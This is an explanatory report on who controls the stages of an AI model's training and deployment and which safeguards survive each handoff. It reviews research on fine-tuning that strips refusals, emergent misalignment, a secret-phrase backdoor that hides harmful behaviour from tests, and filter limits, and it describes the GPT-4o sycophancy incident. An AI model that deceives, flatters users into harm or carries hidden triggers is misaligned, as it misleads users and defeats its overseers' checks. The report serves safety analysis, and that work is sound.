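# Who controls each stage of an AI model's training and deployment, and which safeguards that allows

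## The stages, the parties and the three kinds of safeguard

A large AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against a vast body of examples. Anyone who has a copy of the finished weights can run the model and train it further. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and first released it. Many people never deal with the developer and instead use the model through a bank's app, a cloud company's service or a phone. Each company that provides the model in these ways has some influence on the answers people see.

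Developers test their models before release and make claims based on the results, for example that a model will refuse to help with a chemical weapon. A claim that the developer has checked and stands behind is an alignment guarantee. It covers the model as it was when tested. After a handoff, the point where control of a stage passes to another party, the guarantee may still apply, or the model in use may no longer be the one the developer tested. Anyone who chooses how to release a model, or evaluates that choice, has to work out which is the case.

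### One model from data to retirement

Apertus 1.5 is a convenient model to follow because its makers have published nearly everything about it. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the project with the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the model.

The team began by choosing data. They used only openly available material and honored website owners' opt-outs from crawling, even for data crawled before the opt-out. So even at this stage, the developer did not decide alone. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, distinguish between those who create data, those who store it, those who define a collection and those who train on it. The operator of a site that stores the data may not know that it belongs to a training set.

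Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, came next. In this stage, a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Apertus 1.0 had learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the Alps supercomputer at CSCS. For version 1.5, the team continued training from those weights, using roughly 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. Pretraining a general-purpose model can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some developers rent the chips, so the chips' owner can refuse a project.

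In post-training the developer teaches the model how to behave, including what to refuse. The Apertus team trained its two models on example conversations, then on problems with checkable answers, then on pairs of better and worse responses. Only the small model went through a last step that fits its behaviour to a published charter of values. A guarantee tested on one model therefore does not automatically cover the other, even though they share a name and a charter. Before release the team tested by hand whether the models would help with weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and harmful health advice.

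After that, a party called the host runs the model for users and decides what to build around it. In the terms of the *International AI Safety Report*, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Anyone who downloads Apertus can become its host. Some hosts already offer its optional "thinking" mode as a separate service, although the same model runs with the mode on or off.

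Customers may then fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), which can weaken its refusals even when nobody intends it. The model is later updated and eventually retired, and Sheh and Geappen include retirement among the stages where risks arise. At these stages, the Apertus team has given up most of its control. People must accept an acceptable-use policy before they download the weights, and this requirement also lets the team reach deployers with updates, but the team cannot install an update on anyone's machine.

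| Stage | Who may control it |
|---|---|
| Data selection | The developer; owners of websites and datasets; firms that collect or label data |
| Pretraining | The developer; the owner of rented computers |
| Post-training | The developer; later, anyone who holds the weights |
| Testing | The developer; outside evaluators; any party that tests its own modified version |
| Serving | The developer, a cloud company, a business customer or the owner of a device |
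| Customer fine-tuning | The customer, with or without a host that can reject the job |
| Updating | The developer writes the update; whoever runs the model installs it |
| Retirement | Whoever runs the copy in question |

The literature has no settled names for these parties. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop, lists model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers. Here, "downstream party" means anyone who adapts, runs or builds on a model that another organisation developed.

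A developer that trains a closed model, runs it on its own computers and sells it through its own app comes close to controlling the whole chain, and Partnership on AI describes a trend towards this kind of integration. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single entity controls the whole chain, which is therefore a little too strong as a general rule. Integration simplifies accountability, but it also concentrates control and limits what outsiders can see.

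### Five arrangements in order of falling developer control

Most current practice fits one of five arrangements:

1. The developer serves the model through its own API, an interface by which a customer's software sends requests and gets answers back.
2. Another host, such as a cloud company, runs a model whose weights remain closed to the public.
3. Customers fine-tune a hosted model. They supply training data or rewards, and the provider keeps and runs the weights.
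4. The weights sit on a phone or computer in a locked form.
5. The developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them.

The middle of this order is arguable. With hosted fine-tuning, the weights may never leave the developer's servers, whereas a cloud company that runs a closed model has them on its own machines. Hosted fine-tuning can still be ranked lower because its customers can change how the model behaves, while a cloud company ordinarily serves the model as delivered.

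The idea behind such a list comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which treats a model as both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the model without giving them the file. Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access, and it needs two sorts of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls.

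Withholding part of the file is a poor substitute for running the model on the developer's own systems. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about its often offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use the full model, including its offensive output. A developer that runs the model itself can be more selective. It can monitor how people use the model, block those who break the rules, change the rules, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

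One objection is that this leaves developers with a great deal of power. Shevlane accepts this and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power in the usual sense, since each user can use the model freely but has no say over how others use it.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the choice between open and closed with a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. As a system becomes more open, outside researchers can examine more of it, but the developer finds it harder to control the risks. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes a timetable more than a degree of access. For example, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and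 Solaiman notes that the model might now count as downloadable.

The last two levels, open-weight and fully open, are both often called "open source". Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes a fully open model as one that also comes with its training data, code, methods, intermediate versions and test results. The Open Source Initiative, which publishes a formal definition of open-source AI, likewise reserves the term "Open Source weights" for weights released with the code and information about the training data. Apertus is fully open, and so is Instella-MoE, a smaller model trained on AMD chips. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) promises a saved version from every major training stage.

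The extra material can both help and hurt safety. It lets outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. For instance, researchers used the training data and intermediate versions of Ai2's Olmo 3 model to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate apparent progress. But anyone who wants Apertus without its post-training can simply download the version from before that stage, under the same licence, rather than having to remove the post-training themselves.

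By 2025 attention had moved from what developers release to who can use it in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides practical access into resourcing, technical usability and utility (for example, whether the model works in the user's language). By its figures, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end graphics chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. Most people will therefore use such a model on someone else's computers, and that host can monitor them or refuse them service, much as the developer of a closed model can. The cost is a weak barrier to a well-funded group, though, and smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer.

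### What holds a safeguard in place

Protections against misuse and bad behaviour come in three kinds, according to what they depend on.

A weight-level safeguard is part of the model's weights, so anyone who copies the weights copies the safeguard too. When a chatbot running on a laptop with no internet connection refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the refusal comes from its training. A gap in the model's knowledge is also a weight-level safeguard if the developer created it by filtering the training data.

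Serving-level safeguards operate around the running model. They include filters on requests and answers, account checks, and monitoring. For example, a company suspends an account after its owner spends an afternoon trying to produce scam emails.

A legal safeguard is a duty or ban in a licence, contract or law. For example, a small business accepts one when it ticks a box agreeing not to use the model to impersonate real people.

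The hypothesis for the rest of this report is that a safeguard lasts only while someone willing to enforce it controls the thing it is attached to. Trained refusals depend on who holds the weights, and filters depend on who runs the servers. A licence depends on someone who can detect a breach and act on it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

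Safeguards depend as much on a party's willingness to apply them as on its control of a stage. A host may have all the technical means to filter but no commercial reason to do so. Conversely, *Regulating AI Agents* reports that in some settings software providers have pushed responsibility for risk management onto end users, who lacked the practical means to carry it out.

Filtered training data does not fit the rule neatly. Once the weights are public, nobody enforces the gap in the model's knowledge, but the gap remains until somebody supplies the missing material and trains the model on it. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which removing harmful examples from the training data prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. The rule may need an exception for filtered data, or at least an allowance for safeguards that are hard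 to undo.

### Four questions for every stage

To apply the rule, it helps to ask who can see what happens at each stage, who can change it, who can refuse, and who can undo it.

A hypothetical bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about cards and loans. It picks a closed model that a cloud company runs. It fine-tunes the model on 5,000 old chat transcripts through the cloud company's service, adds a search over its own product leaflets, and puts the result in its app. Under the bank's contract, the model's developer cannot see the conversations.

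The developer can see, change and redo data selection, pretraining and post-training, while the bank can refuse the result only by choosing a different model. The developer tested the general model, but the bank is running a modified one. Unless the bank or the cloud company repeats the tests, nobody knows whether the guarantee still holds.

Once the assistant is running, the bank sees the conversations, and the cloud company sees whatever the contract allows it to log. The bank can block an abusive customer, and the cloud company can cut off the bank. The bank can easily undo fine-tuning as long as the unmodified model is still available. The developer and the cloud company decide how long to offer that model, and they may retire it on a date that does not suit the bank.

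Now suppose the assistant starts telling people they qualify for loans they cannot have. The bank hears about it first, from complaints, and can switch the assistant off within minutes. Finding the cause will take longer, because the transcripts may contain old lending rules, the search may have fetched the wrong leaflet, or the cloud company may have installed a new version of the model. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages.

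In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that he or she feels overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The passing complaint becomes a formal report, even though every component may have worked as its owner intended.

If the bank had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, it could answer "we can" to nearly all four questions from serving onwards. It would also have to take over the filters, logs and updates that the cloud company had handled. The developer could not monitor the bank's use of the model or switch it off, but it might still have a licence to invoke against the bank if it learned of a breach.

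## What later training does to a model's alignment

The bank in the earlier example fine-tuned its model on old customer chats, which presumably included no requests for help with fraud or weapons. The model may still refuse less often than it did when the developer tested it, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that post-training set, and refusals are among the easiest behaviors to disrupt.

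Fine-tuning can make the bank's model stop refusing harmful requests. It can also change the model's general character and honesty, so that it lies or gives vicious advice in reply to innocent questions. Either change can happen without the other. The developer's test results may also no longer apply, even if the model's behaviour has improved.

### Why the last round of training matters most

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Post-training mostly determines how a model uses that knowledge. *aiXamine* (2026) compares models of the same family that differ only in size, and models with the same base architecture but different post-training. Post-training affected how safely a model behaved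 more than size did, although very small models may lack the capacity to generalise from safety training at all.

Whoever trains the model last can therefore influence it a great deal for little money. The bank, which could never afford pretraining, can easily afford a fine-tuning job.

A fine-tuning example consists of a request and a desired answer. The training program works out how probable the current model finds each token of that answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the answer more probable. In symbols, for a request $x$ with desired answer $y$, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

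$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Nothing in this sum rewards the model for keeping its refusals. If an adjustment improves the answers about loans and also makes a refusal less likely somewhere else, the procedure has no reason to avoid it.

### How little it takes to weaken refusals

Much later work builds on an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's service for customers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers with the worst grade.

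Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples raised the rate at which it complied with harmful requests from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. OpenAI's screening of training jobs did not prevent this. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred. Both models also complied with harmful requests unlike those in their training examples. The models are old, and the researchers reported their results to OpenAI before publication, so the figures are best treated as historical.

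The same team then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly raised the rates somewhat less. The starting rates differ from those above because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Refusals to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals.

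This loss is much smaller than the loss from harmful data, but it matters more for most organisations because they don't want to remove any safeguards. The bank wants its model to keep refusing and controls the last round of training, but it can still lose the refusals. The hypothesis that a safeguard lasts while someone willing to enforce it is in control therefore needs the further condition that this person also checks that the safeguard is still there.

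### Two explanations

One explanation is that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared the aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the unaligned models they were trained from. It measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed at each position in a harmful answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model would continue it much as the unaligned one would.

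They also tried supplying only the first few words of the unaligned models' answers. Starting the unaligned Llama's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. A model that has begun to refuse tends to keep refusing because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't write ones that start explaining how to commit a burglary and then stop to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model itself produces, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. Later training therefore only has to change the first few tokens to undo the refusals. When the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat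 on harmful examples, the predictions for those tokens changed most.

That explains how quickly alignment is lost, but not the content of the harmful answers that follow. Ten examples cannot teach a model 11 fields of wrongdoing, so the abilities must have been there already. The other explanation is that safety training is a thin layer over abilities that remain. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises related research, in which safe behaviour depends on a sparse set of weights and fine-tuning lets a model revert towards what it learned from the far larger body of pretraining data.

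Both explanations are probably right, but they have different consequences for a developer. Shallowness looks fixable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as a standard method in all three models tested, and the suppression extended well beyond the opening words. The underlying abilities are harder to deal with. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, deeper refusals make the safeguards harder to remove but don't prevent their removal.

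Neither explanation makes it easy to predict which harmless data will damage a model's alignment. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that safety declined after training on school mathematics, film-review sentiment and code. It treats this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They kept the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets but replaced the answers with the model's own. Training on these did far less harm than training on people's answers, so the newness of the material seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself.

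Careful data selection may not be enough, however. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) selected the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training, but attacks on models trained on them still succeeded more than 52% of the time. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the loss of alignment is too fast and too dependent on the task to be random drift, and that similarity between datasets does not predict it. Other researchers do find a link between similarity and the loss.

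### Newer models, and fine-tuning that does little harm

The effect persisted beyond the models of 2023. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times for each combination, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, so even a light modification can weaken refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports serious safety losses in Llama-3.1-8B after only 100 Alpaca examples, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound.

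A year after the work by Fraser's team, three of the same researchers contributed to a study that found a much milder effect. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) objected that earlier experiments had chosen their training settings more or less arbitrarily, whereas a real customer trains until the model is good at its task. They trained four models on Alpaca and on four harmless datasets with checkable answers, and followed each model through five passes over the data. On the checkable tasks, harmfulness generally rose in the first pass or two and then fell back. Both models with 8 billion parameters ended about as safe as they began. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became less safe, while Qwen-3-4B, which had started with a high rate of harmful answers, improved.

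They also found that some apparent losses of safety were measurement errors. Models trained on multiple-choice questions started answering everything with a single letter, including requests for help with crimes. The automatic judge marked many of these letters as unsafe, but a reply of "B" to a question about poison, though faulty, doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

These results suggest that the loss of alignment from harmless fine-tuning varies greatly with the data, the model and the length of training, and that a customer cannot tell beforehand how large it will be, so they do not show that such fine-tuning is safe. The models tested are also small, mostly with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

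A customer can reduce the loss of alignment by mixing examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 refusals added, the rate after fine-tuning was 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. The reduction was larger with harmful data, where adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples lowered the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. The rate stayed above its original level in every case.

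### When a narrow lesson spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a different kind of damage, which they named emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 team fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code, which the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

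Two control datasets helped isolate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. Betley's team suggested that what mattered was the malicious intent implied by the unrequested flaws.

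OpenAI researchers soon showed that code was not necessary either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 requests in each. Wrong advice in every field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same requests did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding wrong answers during reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment spread similarly in models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

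Open-weight models vary widely in how much fine-tuning changes their behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight of them on 13 datasets and tested each resulting model on eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. They compute the shift as $(r' - r)/(1 - r)$, where $r$ and $r'$ are the rates of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5, because the rate has moved half of the way from 20% to 100%.

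| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

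Matched training on good answers to the same requests produced shifts near zero. Model size showed no clear relation to the result. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than a 4-billion-parameter Gemma. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost competence. The near-zero shift for Qwen3.8-27B looks encouraging, but the add-on matrices may not have reached enough of the model, which has an unusual architecture. Each figure comes from a single training run per dataset.

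Deception rose in every model, though it was common to begin with. Refusal rates changed much less, and the largest average change was a fall of 6.3 percentage points. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *An Emergent Mirage* that their misaligned model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, while its answers to harmful questions stayed largely the same. By contrast, Wang and colleagues tested an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse, and it showed no general malice, though it had a few narrow faults, one of them serious (it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users). A test of refusals can therefore completely miss a change in a model's character.

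In the experiments by Wang's team, models became misaligned once about a quarter of the health answers in their training data were wrong, or three quarters of the code was insecure. Few companies have records that bad, so an ordinary business seems unlikely to cause this by accident. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted in an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues had seen only mild misalignment from human-written data, in models that had also become slightly incoherent.

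### Why it spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to "personas". A model reads about many kinds of character in pretraining, and one easy way to fit a dataset full of bad advice is to become more like a character who would give it. The model then adopts the rest of that character's behaviour too. They looked for this with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature responded strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned versions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models and traces the features to web texts about villains and domination.

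Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the persona account is misleading. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representation. The closer the question, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and what they call evilness. A model that was only told to act evil showed no such pattern. They also isolated the internal direction that seemed to carry misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

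These results are strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a single evil character. They fit better with a weaker version, in which fine-tuning strengthens various unpleasant features, more in some contexts than in others. Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open, since each account rests on different models, data and training methods. Whichever account is right, people testing a fine-tuned model can use the finding that problems are most likely on questions that resemble the training data.

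### Reversing the effect, or hiding it

At first, misalignment looked easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

Rao and colleagues repaired Qwen2.5-14B even faster, with about 40 examples, and the repaired model then seemed to resist further bad training. They later noticed that their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but their result shows how easily an artefact of the data can be mistaken for a real repair.

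Dubiński and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that standard tests may miss misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, a common way to dilute bad data. With 20% insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked it to format them as Python code. In another experiment, they trained it on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

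Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in, but some misalignment remained. After 10,000 helpful examples, the model that had learned from insecure code appeared aligned on the standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned under the Python format. That rate is low but not trivial for a service with millions of users.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable in that setting. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that models trained this way scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues agree that the method helps under ordinary conditions, but in several of their experiments, instructions that resembled the one from training brought the misalignment back.

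### Whether the old test results still count

After fine-tuning, a model may be more or less safe than the developer's test results indicate. The Qwen-3-4B model became safer, so earlier results would have understated its safety. Often only the party that did the fine-tuning knows that the model needs to be tested again.

Rerunning the developer's test once gives only a rough answer. Fraser and colleagues repeatedly trained the same model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and other chance elements. In the worst case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Results also varied more across repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model than across repeated tests of the original. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that changing the set of questions or the automatic judge could change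 the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had done harm.

An overall score can also hide what has changed. Domingues and colleagues looked at pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions most studies use to measure emergent misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception.

Someone may also deliberately hide the change. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the phrase and 63.3% with it. A clean test result is therefore much better evidence of safety if the bank fine-tuned the model itself than if the model came from a stranger.

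The bank's trained model is best compared with the model it started from. The bank can give both versions the same prompts several times: harmful requests, innocent personal questions, and questions about cards and loans in the exact format its app uses. The card and loan questions are the least likely to be in a developer's general test, and after training on 5,000 bank chats, they would be the most likely to reveal a fault.

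## Models served only by their developer

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can intervene in every request and can later change what it allows. OpenAI chose this arrangement for GPT-3 in 2020, partly to earn money. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it also wanted to be able to respond to misuse, because nobody can adjust access to an openly released model that turns out to have harmful uses.

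### One request through a closed API

Suppose an engineer wants to confirm that her company has properly fixed a published security flaw. She asks GPT-5.5 to write a program that exploits the flaw, to try on a test machine. OpenAI uses a request like this as an example, with a 2025 flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. On an ordinary account, she gets a notice that the chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, with a suggestion to rephrase the request or apply for authorised access.

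The service checks her account before it processes her prompt. Her software sends a key that identifies the account and determines which models it may use. The developer can ban the account or limit how many requests it makes in a given period. This rate limit slows down anyone trying thousands of rewordings. For its hacking model GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from specially approved projects and from internet addresses on an approved list. An account check cannot establish who is using the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions attempted misuse by people who had stolen business customers' credentials.

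The service then places the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, before her message. These instructions are ordinary text, so the developer can rewrite them within hours and without retraining the model, but the model may not follow them reliably.

The request next goes through an input filter, usually a separate, smaller AI model trained to recognise requests about subjects such as malware or biological weapons. The filter can block or divert a request. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the service for Anthropic's Fable 5 can pass risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

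If the request gets through, the model answers or refuses as it was trained to. This training is the only safeguard on the route that is built into the model's weights. An output filter then checks the answer, which helps when someone has disguised a dangerous request so well that the danger is visible only in the answer.

Finally, the service logs the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include the prompt, the answer and the filters' results. Automated systems, and sometimes employees, can search the logs for patterns that aren't visible in any single request. A person might ask for the parts of a malicious program in forty separate chats, each of which looks harmless. Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so a check that discards each exchange after examining it will miss such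 misuse.

Misuse that the developer finds in its logs can lead to slower but larger responses. With Microsoft's help, OpenAI disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without OpenAI seeing their activity. The developer can also train new filters on the misuse it has found, retrain the model or withdraw it.

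### How often the filters intervene, and how often they are wrong

Forrester reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5's filters divert fewer than 5% of sessions to the weaker model. Anthropic also said that its testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any subject.

The 5% figure is easy to misread as an error rate. It counts every intervention, right or wrong, and most users of a general-purpose model have no harmful intentions. If $p$ is the share of sessions that are malicious, $s$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of innocent sessions that it stops by mistake, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

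$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

A filter can be quite accurate and still mostly stop honest users when malicious sessions are rare. Suppose one session in a thousand is malicious, and the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. In a million sessions, it stops 950 malicious ones and 9,990 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

The safeguards seem to reduce performance on ordinary work only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results for Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use. Both are the same underlying model, and Fable's safeguards account for any difference in their scores. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

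Wrongful refusals affect security professionals much more, because their legitimate requests look like an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them met high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns that even customers the company has approved for security work should expect some blocks on permitted tasks while it tries to reduce false positives.

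None of these figures measures the share of harmful requests that get past the filters, which matters most to someone relying on them. Testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is encouraging, but it depends on how hard they tried, and narrower methods that work on one subject may still exist.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI took back

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update meant to improve the default personality of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one test described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness for a user who had asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

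OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to the company putting too much weight on short-term feedback. The model's training used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. People often like flattery when they receive it, so a model that learns from immediate reactions can learn to flatter.

In OpenAI's account of its testing, quoted by Willison (2025), automated evaluations of the update looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their doubts concerned tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was giving the evaluations and user trials more weight than the testers' impressions.

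OpenAI could have foreseen this fault and tested for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published specification for its models has a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had not made compliance with that section a condition of release.

OpenAI repaired the model much faster than it could have retrained it. On Sunday, chief executive Sam Altman said publicly that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", CTV News reported. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm while it prepared a full reversal. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. By Tuesday, free users had it back, and Altman expected paying users to have it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). None of ChatGPT's users, who then numbered about 500 million a week, had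 to install anything.

Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop the use of existing copies.

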